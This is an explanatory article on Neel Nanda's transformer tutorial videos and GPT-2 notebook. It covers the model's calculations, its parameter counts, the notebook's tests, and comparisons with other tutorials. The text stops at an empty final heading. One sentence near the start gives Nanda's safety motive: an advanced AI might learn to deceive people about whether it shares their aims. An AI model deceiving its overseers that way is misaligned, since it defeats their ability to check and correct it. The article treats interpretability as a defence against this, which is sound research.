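# Neel Nanda's "What is a Transformer?" videos and GPT-2-from-scratch notebook

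## What the tutorial is and why Nanda recommends it

"What is a Transformer?" is the first of two teaching videos by Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies how language models work internally. In the second video, Nanda writes GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch in code. In the accompanying notebook, learners write the same model themselves. Nanda made the videos and notebook for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, which algorithms it has learned.

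A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, and no person chooses them. Developers can therefore build a network that does its task well without knowing how it does it. When Filan (2023) asked Nanda on the podcast AXRP what the field was, Nanda compared it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. He meant this strictly, in that a researcher should be able to give the intermediate steps by which a particular trained network turns input into output, even if finding them takes a lot of work.

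Nanda had by then worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research, and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He does this work mainly for safety. He expects programs that match or exceed human intelligence, and he thinks it may be hard to tell whether such a program does what people want because it shares their aims or because it has learned to deceive them. Examining the program's internals would give people another way to check. He also told Filan that the field might be "completely doomed" because its successes had come on tidy, algorithmic tasks, often in small models, and the methods could stop working above some level of difficulty. At that time he counted three well-understood circuits (groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation) in real language models, and he wanted at least twenty.

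Most of this research concerns transformers, the neural network architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are chunks of text represented as integers from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks, work on each position separately. The numbers the model computes from an input are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

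GPT-2 Small, the version that learners rebuild, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Nanda gives its size as 80 million parameters in the demo notebook for TransformerLens, the software library he wrote for inspecting and editing a model's activations. The usual figure of 124 million is higher mainly because it includes the table that turns tokens into vectors. Either count is tiny by today's standards, and the model is convenient for teaching because it runs on free hardware.

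GPT-2's age is less of a problem than it may seem. The same library loads more than 40 open GPT-style models into one common architecture, which works only because those models are built from much the same parts. Findings from small models can also carry over to larger ones. Nanda told Filan that he and his colleagues at Anthropic found a simple circuit, the induction head, in two-layer models with attention heads but no MLPs, and then in every transformer they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. Other teachers have also chosen GPT-2. AI Engineer describes a workshop at its 2025 World's Fair that walked programmers through the model in a web browser. The instructor had earlier built GPT-2 Small entirely from Excel functions.

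In their *Barebones Guide* to the field's prerequisites, Nanda and Smith say that the need to know the architecture in detail is probably the biggest difference between mechanistic interpretability and ordinary machine learning, where one can often treat the model as a black box. An interpretability researcher spends the day loading a model, looking at its weights and activations, and changing some of them to see what happens. The researcher can learn little from a change without knowing what the changed number feeds into.

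The Filan interview gives an example. A language model receives the word "nappies" as two tokens but evidently comes to represent it as one word. Information in GPT-2 travels only from earlier positions to later ones, so a representation of the whole word cannot appear before the second token. A researcher who looked for it at the first token would find nothing and might conclude that the model had no such representation.

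### The two videos and the notebook

The first video explains what a transformer is and how its parts fit together. Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* lists it as one hour long and the coding video as 1.5 hours. A third-party listing gives 1 hour 19 minutes for the coding video, so Nanda was probably rounding up.

The notebook has two versions. The completed one, the Clean Transformer Demo, is a working GPT-2 with explanations. The template leaves the code for the learner to write and includes tests that show whether each piece works. Learners can use both in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser, which includes free use of a GPU. Nanda tells beginners to write their code there and "not get involved in tech setup".

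The completed version also serves as an introduction to TransformerLens' code. Nanda designed the library with a single implementation to cover many slightly different models, and he admits in its *Getting Started* page that this makes the code hard to read. He tells people who want to understand the library to begin with the Clean Transformer Demo, because it has the same internal architecture and activation names. Someone who has worked through the notebook can then start a first experiment in TransformerLens without having to learn new names.

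People usually date the videos to 2022, but the listing with the shorter running time dates both to 1 May 2023. They probably came out in late 2022 or the first weeks of 2023. In the interview Filan published on 4 February 2023, Nanda was already sending listeners to a YouTube channel with paper walkthroughs "and other interpretability tutorials", though he did not name these two. A reader of the *Barebones Guide* also posted a comment linking to the notebook template in a repository named Easy-Transformer. EasyTransformer was the library's name before it became TransformerLens, and Nanda was using the new name by the time of the interview. So the template, which he made to accompany the second video, had probably been around for a while by then. The May date may belong to a later upload or to the listing itself.

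### How the recommendation changed

Nanda was telling people to write GPT-2 before he had made a tutorial for it. An older version of the *Barebones Guide* called coding and training your own tiny GPT-2 a "good (but hard) exercise". For help, it linked to a basic training script and suggested borrowing from the EasyTransformer code. When the links later broke and a reader asked about them, Nanda replied that he had since made his own transformer tutorial, which "in my extremely biased opinion" was better, especially for interpretability. He updated the guide to recommend the two videos and the template.

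In the current text, Nanda and Smith ask readers to fill out the template without copying and pasting. They still say, in almost the same words as before, that anyone who can do the exercise "basically fully" understands the transformer architecture, but the exercise has changed. The old one began with an empty file and ended with a trained model. The new one supplies a structure and tests, and its description ends at a working implementation, without mentioning training. The new exercise is surely better for beginners, who are far less likely to get stuck and give up. It is less clear whether completing it shows as much about what they understand, and the original claim was in any case a teacher's judgement, not based on measurements.

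The *Barebones Guide* also lists what Nanda expects people to know before they start: linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, and PyTorch, the programming framework the notebook uses. The suggested targets are modest, such as getting a linear regression, one of the simplest models, running on a GPU in Colab. Nanda and Smith think most people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need, and they wrote the guide partly to make the field less intimidating.

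"Concrete Steps to Get Started in Mechanistic Interpretability" followed in 2022 and became the guide Nanda sent most newcomers to. He described it to Filan as an attempt to take someone who is excited but knows nothing about the field to the point of trying original research. The first step is general machine learning, which a reader has covered after writing and training a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The second is to understand transformers by building what Nanda calls a "gears-level" model of them, which covers what the weights and activations are, how the parts fit together, and which kinds of algorithm such a network could or could not carry out. A reader has finished this step after writing GPT-2 in the template notebook, again without copying and pasting. The guide then turns to TransformerLens and, optionally, to the field's wider set of concepts.

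Nanda has also revised this guide. The main resource for the transformer step is now a written tutorial by Callum McDougall, who produced a set of interpretability exercises with solutions and diagrams, and the videos are listed as a bonus. The template is still the measure of success. Nanda was evidently willing to let other people explain transformers, as long as the learner ended up writing the model.

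Nanda wrote the quickstart guide for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, where participants had two or three days to produce something. Its first instruction is to watch "What is a Transformer?", and the next steps are to skim the TransformerLens demo, copy it into a new notebook and pick an open problem. In the fuller list of resources, he marks the conceptual video "Important" and the coding video with its template "Recommended", adding that the coding part is "not essential to do fully, but will help a lot".

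How much it helps depends on the project, and here the quickstart is more specific than the other guides:

- For a project that looks for patterns in the text that most activates a given neuron, participants don't really need to understand how transformers work.
- For a model trained on a toy algorithmic problem, they need the basics but can skip complications such as tokenization.
- For the study of small language models, which Nanda says should feel a lot like real research in the field, they "definitely" want the basics, and having implemented a transformer is "pretty helpful".

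So even Nanda does not treat the coding exercise as a prerequisite for all interpretability work. It matters most to people who will trace what happens inside a language model.

Nanda changed the order again in a new guide to entering the field, published in September 2025. Coding a simple transformer such as GPT-2 from scratch is still the first item under the basics, but the coding tutorial he names for it is now chapter 1.1 of ARENA, a training programme and free curriculum in technical AI safety. The two videos, which start from the basics, come just below, and he suggests that anyone who isn't sure what to do begin with them. Their role is smaller than in the hackathon guide, but Nanda was still recommending them nearly three years later, after the field had changed a great deal.

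### Learning by writing code

All these guides reflect a view about how people learn this subject. In "Concrete Steps" Nanda advises spending at least a third of one's study time writing code and playing with the insides of models. He argues that experiments on small models take minutes, rather than the hours or days common in machine learning, so a learner can form a guess and find out almost at once whether it was wrong, which reading doesn't allow. For the same reason, he sees no sharp line between studying a paper and doing research, since a properly engaged reader will load the model and test the paper's claims.

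Nanda goes further in the 2025 guide, advising learners to pick up the minimum as fast as possible, spend at most a month on it, and then move to small research projects of one to five days each. They can fill gaps as the projects expose them. He warns academically minded people in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

Nanda's advice to keep the basics minimal is in some tension with his demand for a deep understanding of the architecture, which means spending many hours rebuilding a model that anyone can download in a minute. His reason, as far as one can tell from the guides, is that this understanding is one of the few things a researcher can't easily pick up along the way. Researchers can look up an unfamiliar technique when a project calls for it, but they may not notice that their picture of how information moves through the model is wrong.

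The tutorial takes a moderate amount of time, by Nanda's own estimates. In the quickstart he allows 2 to 8 hours for the template, or roughly 4.5 to 10.5 hours with the videos. When a reader of "Concrete Steps" asked how long each stage should take, he guessed 10 to 20 hours for the transformer implementation, 10 to 40 for the machine learning that comes before it, 10 to 20 for the tools and 5 to 20 for learning about the field. The two estimates for transformers barely overlap. He most likely wrote the lower one for people with a single weekend, who he had already said didn't need to finish the exercise. A learner who wants to complete every part should plan on the higher one.

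Nanda said he was "extremely uncertain" about these numbers and bad at time estimates in general, and that the time needed would vary wildly with what a person already knew and how deep they chose to go. He left the figures out of the post because he worried that someone would read "under 20 hours", need 60 to do the work properly, and feel bad about it.

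## How the tutorial explains GPT-2's calculations

In the notebook, learners write a function that takes a list of integers and returns a table of scores. Its calculations are all look-ups, additions, multiplications and a few simple curves, so one can follow a short prompt all the way through. In *Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, mandliya showed that Nanda's version of GPT-2 Small continues "I live in France, and I speak" with "French". mandliya's rebuild keeps Nanda's array shapes and part names so that it can load the same weights.

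### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits the prompt into eight tokens, most of them a word together with the space before it. Nanda's library adds a start marker in front, which makes nine positions. OpenAI built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. GPT-2's vocabulary includes 50,000 of these merged tokens and one extra token that marks the end of a text.

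The tokens form an array of shape [1, 9], for one text with nine positions. The first number is the batch size, the number of texts the model processes in parallel, which stays at 1 here.

The model then swaps each integer for a vector. It looks up the token's row in a table of learned numbers, W_E, and adds the row for the token's position from a second table, W_pos:

`x = W_E[token] + W_pos[position]`

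W_E has 50,257 rows. W_pos has 1,024, so GPT-2 can't handle a text longer than 1,024 tokens. Every row is 768 numbers long, so the initial residual stream has shape [1, 9, 768]. Without the position table W_pos, a token would enter the first layer as the same vector wherever it appeared in the text.

Twelve layers follow, and each carries out the same two steps:

`x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))`

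`x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))`

Layer normalisation rescales the 768 numbers at one position, without regard to the other positions:

`LayerNorm(x) = w · (x − mean) / √(variance + 0.00001) + b`

The mean and variance are taken over the 768 numbers, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The model learns w and b, which have 768 entries each. Attention and the MLP receive this normalised copy, while the stream stays unnormalised until the end of the model. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* lists this as something readers can overlook.

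In the attention step, each of the 12 heads has its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, of size 768 by 64. Multiplying a position's normalised vector by them, and adding a bias to each result, gives a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. Over all heads, each of these three arrays has shape [1, 9, 12, 64]. The head then compares the query at every position with the key at every position:

`score = query · key / √64`

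This produces a 9 by 9 grid for each head, so the scores have shape [1, 12, 9, 9]. A causal mask overwrites every score that would let a position attend to a later one, leaving 45 of the 81 entries in each grid. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these to take a weighted average of the values, again with shape [1, 9, 12, 64]. Each head multiplies its average by an output matrix, W_O, of size 64 by 768. The layer sums the 12 results, adds a bias, and adds the total to the residual stream.

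The MLP's formula uses two matrices, W_in and W_out:

`MLP(x) = GELU(x W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out`

W_in widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and W_out brings it back to 768. Researchers call each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers a neuron. Between these steps, GELU multiplies each number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero. GPT-2 uses a close approximation of this function. Without a nonlinear function between them, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, so widening the vector would have no benefit.

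After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, of size 768 by 50,257. The resulting logits have shape [1, 9, 50257], and softmax converts them into probabilities:

`p_i = exp(logit_i) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)`

The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position, which comes to over 450,000 numbers for this short prompt. The row at "live" scores the candidates to follow "I live", and the row at "in" scores those to follow "I live in". These are real predictions because the mask prevents each row from drawing on the token it is supposed to predict. All the rows are useful during training, since each has a known right answer. To generate text, a program uses only the last row to pick a token, appends that token to the prompt and runs the model again.

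### One attention step by hand

Suppose a head compares the query at the third position of a text with the keys at positions one, two and three, and the dot products are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64, which is 8, gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head's weighted average is therefore 0.665 times the first value vector, plus 0.245 times the second, plus 0.090 times the third.

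Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. Without the division by 8, softmax applied to 16, 8 and 0 would give the first position more than 99.9% of the weight. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, training gets very little signal about how to adjust the others.

Now suppose the same three products belong to a query at the second position. The third position comes later, so the mask replaces the third score with a huge negative number, whose exponential is effectively zero. The other two exponentials sum to 10.107, and the weights become 0.731, 0.269 and 0.

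The order of these operations matters. If the programmer applied softmax first and then deleted the third weight, the other two would sum to only 0.910, and a future token would still have affected them because softmax divides by a sum that includes it. The scaling is just as easy to misplace. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, LP's notes on a later version of this exercise, gives an attention formula that divides by the square root after the softmax, which would make the weights sum to one eighth. LP's code correctly divides before the softmax.

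### Reading from the residual stream and adding to it

Interpretability researchers generally use a description of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They arranged the underlying mathematics, which they didn't claim was new, to help people find out which part of a model did what. Most introductions instead describe a neural network as a chain in which each layer transforms the output of the one before, which is accurate for GPT-2 but not very helpful for that purpose.

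The tutorial describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each attention head or MLP reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Because heads and MLPs only add to the stream, the final vector at each position in GPT-2 Small is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and some fixed biases. A researcher can ask how much each of these terms contributed to the logit for a token such as "French".

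Elhage and colleagues rewrote the standard formula to treat heads as separate terms. Programmers usually join the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, because that runs faster. Splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives exactly the same answer. The code mandliya wrote to match Nanda's version keeps each head's matrices separate, which makes it easy to examine or alter one head without changing the others.

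The array shapes show that only attention moves information between positions, since the grid of attention scores is the only array with two position axes. Normalisation, the MLP and the final output step process each position separately.

A head also makes two separable calculations. W_Q and W_K determine which positions it draws on, and W_V and W_O determine what it carries over from them. Once the weights in a row are fixed, the content depends only on the source positions. With A for the grid of weights, and leaving out biases, the whole head reduces to:

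`head(x) = A x W_V W_O`

The induction head shows how these pieces work together. This circuit, which Nanda and colleagues found in every transformer they examined with at least two layers, lets a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a text that contains "James Bond" and later "James" again. In an early layer, one head at "Bond" attends to the previous position and adds a record to the stream at "Bond" that the previous token was "James". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "James" has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Bond" and its output raises the logit for "Bond". The two heads can be many layers apart, because what the first one writes stays in the stream unless another component cancels it. A one-layer model can't do this, because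 the vector at "Bond" starts with no information about the token before it.

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, 48 for each of the 768 dimensions in the residual stream they write to. Because so many neurons share so few dimensions, Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be hard to interpret. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons mainly free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote.

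They worked out the framework on models much simpler than the one learners build, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left biases and layer normalisation out of the equations. They called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. Biases are easy to put back, but layer normalisation is harder to handle. Its division step depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one head's output on the logits depends on what every other component has added. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* says this has long made it harder to split a model into circuits, and shows that further training can produce a GPT-2 Small that works without the step. In the GPT-2 that learners write, which keeps the step, the residual stream is exactly a sum, but a researcher who wants to divide a logit among its sources has to treat the normalisation scale as fixed.

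### Counting the parameters

The shapes given above are enough to work out the size of the model.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, 12 layers | 12 × (4 × 768 × 768 + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 |
| MLPs, 12 layers | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 |
| Layer norms, 12 layers | 12 × 4 × 768 | 36,864 |
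| Final layer norm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Thomas's interactive calculator, *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, gives the same total. One layer has 7,087,872 parameters and twelve have about 85 million, close to Nanda's figure of 80 million.

The table has no row for the output matrix W_U because OpenAI's GPT-2 doesn't store a separate one. It reuses the transpose of the token embedding matrix, which is called weight tying. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* loads the released model and shows that both matrices contain the same numbers.

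Nanda's version keeps separate embedding and unembedding matrices, as mandliya points out, which brings the total to 163,037,184 parameters. It also has an output bias of 50,257 zeros that GPT-2 lacks, so a learner who counts every entry in code like this will get 163,087,441. Neither difference changes the predictions, because the bias is all zeros and the two matrices hold the same numbers once the learner loads OpenAI's weights. The matrices would differ only if someone trained the model further.

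Separate embedding and unembedding matrices suit the residual-stream description better. Elhage and colleagues consider the direct path, in which a token's embedding passes down the stream to the output without any layer acting on it. This path can at most reflect which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With tied weights, and leaving normalisation aside, its score for "Obama" after "Barack" must equal its score for "Barack" after "Obama", because both are the dot product of the same two vectors. Other parts of the model then have to make the two scores differ.

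The parameter count also shows that attention is a smaller part of GPT-2 than lessons on transformers can easily suggest. Thomas (2026) built an untied GPT-2 and was surprised that the input and output matrices held almost half of its parameters. Thomas observed that people may overestimate attention's share because it takes the most explaining. In the tied model, attention accounts for 23% of the parameters and the MLPs for 46%. Elhage and colleagues put the MLPs at two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Nanda puts the query and key weights, which determine where information moves, at one sixth. Both fractions are right for the twelve layers but too high for GPT-2 Small as a whole, because its vocabulary table is large relative to its layers.

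### What has changed since GPT-2

Recent open models differ from GPT-2 in nearly every component, but a learner can make most of the changes in a few lines of code.

Many models use rotary positions instead of a table of position embeddings. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. Position then affects the attention scores without any position vector entering the residual stream. This can affect which circuits a researcher should expect. Nanda describes a second way to build an induction circuit, in which one head copies the position of an earlier "James" and another looks one place further on. This circuit needs position information in the residual stream, as in GPT-2. Nanda adds that a model with rotary positions could in theory work out absolute positions from the causal mask, so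 the architecture alone doesn't rule the circuit out.

RMSNorm has largely replaced layer normalisation. It doesn't subtract the mean and usually has no bias, but it still divides by the size of the vector, so it poses the same difficulty for interpretability.

The MLP typically has a third matrix, which acts as a gate:

`MLP(x) = (SiLU(x W_gate) · (x W_in)) W_out`

SiLU is a function similar to GELU, and the dot denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. A neuron's activation is now the product of two values computed from the residual stream, so a researcher has to look at two sets of input weights to see what makes the activation large.

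In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates long texts. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own grid of attention weights and its own output matrix, but the heads are less independent of each other than in GPT-2.

Some models also replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, a large set of MLPs from which a small routing function picks a few for each token. This lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

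Weight tying has become less common too. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek V3 all keep separate input and output embeddings, as Nanda's version of GPT-2 does, whereas OpenAI's version ties them. Biases on the queries, keys and values have also become less common, although Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g*, reports that they appeared to help in a small GPT-2-style model.

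The main explanation still holds after all of these changes. The models still turn tokens into vectors, add each component's output to a residual stream and read logits off the end at every position. The attention example also works as before, except that the scores now include the effect of the rotation and the divisor depends on the size of the head. Each expert in a mixture works on one position at a time, as GPT-2's MLP does. The claim that only attention moves information between positions is the least likely to hold. Some recent open models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary from each token to the next, so a researcher has to trace information through both kinds of layer.

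## How the learner builds and checks the model

A first attempt at writing a transformer can easily run without errors and still compute the wrong thing, so Nanda starts the notebook with a working GPT-2. The learner inspects it, writes the components one at a time, and compares each with the original before assembling them into a model. The learner then loads OpenAI's trained weights, generates text, and finally trains a small model.

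### The coding sequence

The learner first loads GPT-2 Small and runs it on a short prompt. One function call returns the logits and a cache of the run's activations, stored under fixed names. mandliya installed the branch of Nanda's library made for this notebook and printed a cache of 208 arrays, with 17 for each layer and four from outside the layers. A learner can therefore look up the shape of nearly every intermediate result before writing any code.

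When loading the reference model, the exercise's code turns off all the weight simplifications that Nanda's library applies by default. One of these folds the learned scale and shift of each layer normalisation into the matrices that come after it. Folding keeps the predictions the same but changes the individual weights, which would leave the learner's normalisation code with nothing to load. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows that folding also creates an output bias that GPT-2 never had in training, which adds about 7 to the logit for a comma. This is probably why Nanda's version includes an output bias, even though it is all zeros in the learner's copy.

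The learner then writes layer normalisation, the token embedding, the position embedding, attention, the MLP, the layer that combines those two, and the unembedding, in that order. *GPT-2 From Scratch*, another rebuild based on Nanda's tutorial, lists them in the same order. Layer normalisation is an easy start because it needs little more than a mean and a variance. Attention is by far the longest, at 54 lines in mandliya's code compared with 13 for the token embedding. Each component is a PyTorch class that creates its weights in one method and calculates its output in another, called `forward`.

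Once the learner has built all the pieces, a single command copies OpenAI's weights into their model. PyTorch matches the weights by name, so the query weights of the first layer must be at `blocks.0.attn.W_Q` in both models. mandliya's code sets PyTorch to ignore names that don't match, so if a learner misspells one, PyTorch skips that weight without raising an error and leaves its random starting values in place. A weight with the right name but the wrong shape still causes an error.

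To generate text, the learner repeatedly appends the highest-scoring next token, which is called greedy generation. *transformers explained again*, by a learner who coded along with the video, calls this the simplest method but not the best. mandliya's output shows the weakness. Given a paragraph about a snooker tournament, the model soon wrote that the event "was played in a closed-door, non-competitive manner", then repeated that sentence until the loop ended. According to mnida's *GPT2-Review + SAE*, the last section of the Colab template covers sampling techniques, which learners can use instead.

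The learner can then train a small model with the same code. Technical problems cut the filmed training demonstration short, so the video is less helpful for this step than for the others. In the short training loop, the program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, adjusts the weights and repeats.

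### Shape tests and value tests

The components come with two kinds of test, and mandliya's code contains both. A shape test creates the component with random weights, gives it random input and prints the shapes of the input and output. For layer normalisation, the input has shape [2, 4, 768] and the output should match. Because the three sizes differ, a learner who swaps two axes will usually notice the mistake at once or get an error.

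arena-in-12-weeks' *Build a transformer*, a study guide for the ARENA exercise based on Nanda's videos, recommends keeping a table of shapes while coding. With two prompts of six tokens, the output of every stage before the unembedding has shape [2, 6, 768]. If it changes anywhere else, "that is the bug". The rule applies between components. Inside an attention layer or an MLP, the shapes change several times.

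A value test is much stricter. It proceeds as follows:

1. The test creates the learner's component and copies in the weights of the matching part of GPT-2.
2. It takes an activation from the reference model's cache and feeds it to both components.
3. It compares the outputs number by number and prints the percentage that match.

Two numbers match if they differ by no more than 0.0001 plus a thousandth of the reference value. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

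Testing each component on the reference model's cached activations makes mistakes much easier to locate. If the learner's attention layer took its input from the learner's own embedding code, an error in the embedding would make correct attention code look wrong. With cached activations as input, a low percentage of matching values indicates an error in the component being tested.

The value test misses some mistakes. PyTorch's standard variance function divides by 767, one less than the number of entries, whereas layer normalisation divides by 768. LP sets an option to avoid this, but a learner who forgets it gets normalised values that are about 0.065% too small, which is within the test's tolerance for nearly all of them. The test also can't detect a missing output bias, because the bias it would load is all zeros.

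Both kinds of test print results for the learner to read rather than passing or failing the code automatically. One programmer who followed a similar tutorial reports in *Transformer Lens* that such tests found most of the mistakes, but would have preferred unit tests that a testing framework could run. A learner can easily misread printed results or run the wrong test. The cell under mandliya's MLP repeats the shape test for attention, so mandliya never tests the MLP on its own. That MLP uses the exact GELU function, while GPT-2 uses an approximation. The two differ by less than 0.001 for any input, so the effect on the text is likely to be slight, but comparing values was the obvious way to look for the difference.

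### A missing division

Suppose a learner forgets to divide the attention scores by √64. In the earlier example, a query at the third position had dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the three keys. The correct weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without the division, softmax gives:

`[e^16, e^8, e^0] / (e^16 + e^8 + e^0) ≈ [0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000001]`

The head now copies almost everything from the first position. But the weights are positive and sum to 1, the mask still works, and every array has the right shape, so the shape test prints the same output as it would for correct code.

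The value test compares the results. If the first entries of the three value vectors are 1, 2 and 3, the correct weighted average is 1.425, but the faulty code gives 1.000. The gap is over 250 times the tolerance for a number of that size. In the real test, each head's average also passes through an output matrix first, but errors this large would still show up in most of the output.

The percentage doesn't fall to zero, though, because the first token can attend only to itself. Its weight is 1 with or without the division, so the layer's output there is correct. The test prompt has nine positions, so at least a ninth of the values, about 11%, will match. Forgetting the causal mask would produce a similar score, because only the last position is meant to attend to the whole text, so only its output would be right. A learner who sees a score near 11% can tell the two mistakes apart by printing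 which positions match.

### Checking the whole model

Fluent output is only weak evidence that an implementation is correct. To compare the two models, mandliya generated 100 tokens with the rebuilt GPT-2 and then 100 with the reference. The second loop continued from the first loop's output, so the two printed passages share their first 100 generated tokens regardless of what the reference model would have written there. Comparing all the logits from both models on the same prompt would be a better check and take less time.

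A learner can also check a model before training it. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all positions:

`loss = −ln(p_correct)`

An untrained model has not learned to favour any token. If it gives each of the 50,257 tokens the same probability, its loss is ln(50,257), or about 10.82. In the TransformerLens demo, the trained GPT-2 Small has a loss of 4.18 on a paragraph of documentation, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.5% for the correct token.

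This check assumes small starting weights. LP draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The final normalised vector has 768 entries with a variance of 1, so the logits have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768, or about 0.55. This spread raises the expected loss to about 10.98. mandliya's unembedding weights start with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the logits' standard deviation 50 times larger. An untrained model with those weights would often give high probability to wrong tokens, and its loss would be over 100. The mistake is harmless if the learner replaces the weights with OpenAI's, but they would be a bad starting point for training.

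A correct starting loss doesn't rule out a missing mask. An untrained model can't yet make use of the future tokens available to it, so its loss still begins near 10.8. During training it learns to copy the answer from the next position, and the loss falls much too low. Tests of the model's components can't catch mistakes in the training loop. Nanda, for example, forgot to clear the gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. PyTorch adds new gradients to the old ones by default, so each update also reflected all the earlier batches.

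### Why the code looks the way it does

Nanda wrote the code to be readable rather than fast. Besides keeping the heads separate, it uses separate matrices for queries, keys and values, where many implementations use a single matrix and split the result. Generation is slow because the program reprocesses the whole text for every new token. Commercial systems save the earlier keys and values, which is faster but gives a beginner more to keep track of.

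The most distinctive feature is the use of named axes. Ordinary PyTorch code refers to an array's axes by number, so a reader has to remember that axis 2 is, say, the heads. The einops and einsum tools let the programmer write names instead. With shorter names than mandliya's, the pattern that compares queries with keys is:

`batch query head entry, batch key head entry -> batch head query key`

The part before the arrow describes the two inputs, and the part after it describes the output. `entry` is missing from the output, so einsum multiplies matching entries along that axis and adds them up, which is a dot product. `batch` and `head` appear in both inputs and in the output, so this happens separately for every text and every head. The two position axes, `query` and `key`, have different names, so einsum compares every query with every key. If the programmer had called both `pos`, einsum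 would have compared each query only with the key at its own position.

The axis names help the reader more than the computer. If a learner confuses the head axis with the 64-entry axis, the mismatch between 12 and 64 will usually cause an error. But the two axes of a 9 by 9 grid are the same size, so einsum can't detect which one holds the queries. A learner who swaps their names gets an array of the right shape with the wrong contents, and again needs the value test to find the mistake.

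The structure also prepares learners for TransformerLens, because it uses most of the notebook's names unchanged. One exception is the grid of attention weights, which is called `hook_attn` in the older library that mandliya used and `hook_pattern` in TransformerLens.

The first intervention in the TransformerLens demo shows how writing the model from scratch helps the learner. Nanda takes the value vectors in the first layer, stored in an array with axes for batch, position, head and the 64 entries of each vector, and sets one head's values to zero. The loss on a sentence from the GPT-2 paper's abstract rises from 4.00 to 5.45. Someone who has written the attention layer knows which line of code produced those values. They also know that zeroing them removes what the head would have copied but doesn't change its attention weights.

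### Two other tutorials from January 2023

Two well-known tutorials appeared around the same time as Nanda's. In one, the video "Let's build GPT", OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has learners train a small model on the works of Shakespeare. Archit Manek's notes on the video, *GPT From Scratch*, begin with the text file and two tables that convert characters to integers and back. The model predicts one character at a time, so Karpathy doesn't have to explain a complicated tokenizer. He first trains a much simpler network, then introduces a self-attention block about 79 minutes into the video. He adds multiple heads, the feed-forward layer, residual connections and layer normalisation within the next 15 minutes.

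Jay Mody's *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) takes nearly the opposite approach. It implements the model in very little code, loads OpenAI's GPT-2 weights and generates text. NumPy is a general library for numerical arrays and doesn't calculate gradients, so the code suits running a trained model rather than training one. Mody wanted a simple but technically complete introduction, and a reader can see the entire calculation at once.

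Karpathy's learners see why each part is there, because they add it to a working model and can watch the loss change. But they have no reference answer, so if they forget to scale the attention scores, training can partly compensate by making the queries smaller, and the finished model may still write passable Shakespeare. Nanda's and Mody's learners load weights that OpenAI trained for one exact calculation, so the same mistake damages the output. Nanda's learners can also use his value tests to find which component to fix.

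Karpathy's tutorial is probably the better choice for someone who wants to know how a language model is made. Mody's is the quickest way to see all of GPT-2 on a page or two. Nanda's is the most useful for interpretability, because researchers in that field usually start with a trained model.

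## How courses and learners have used it

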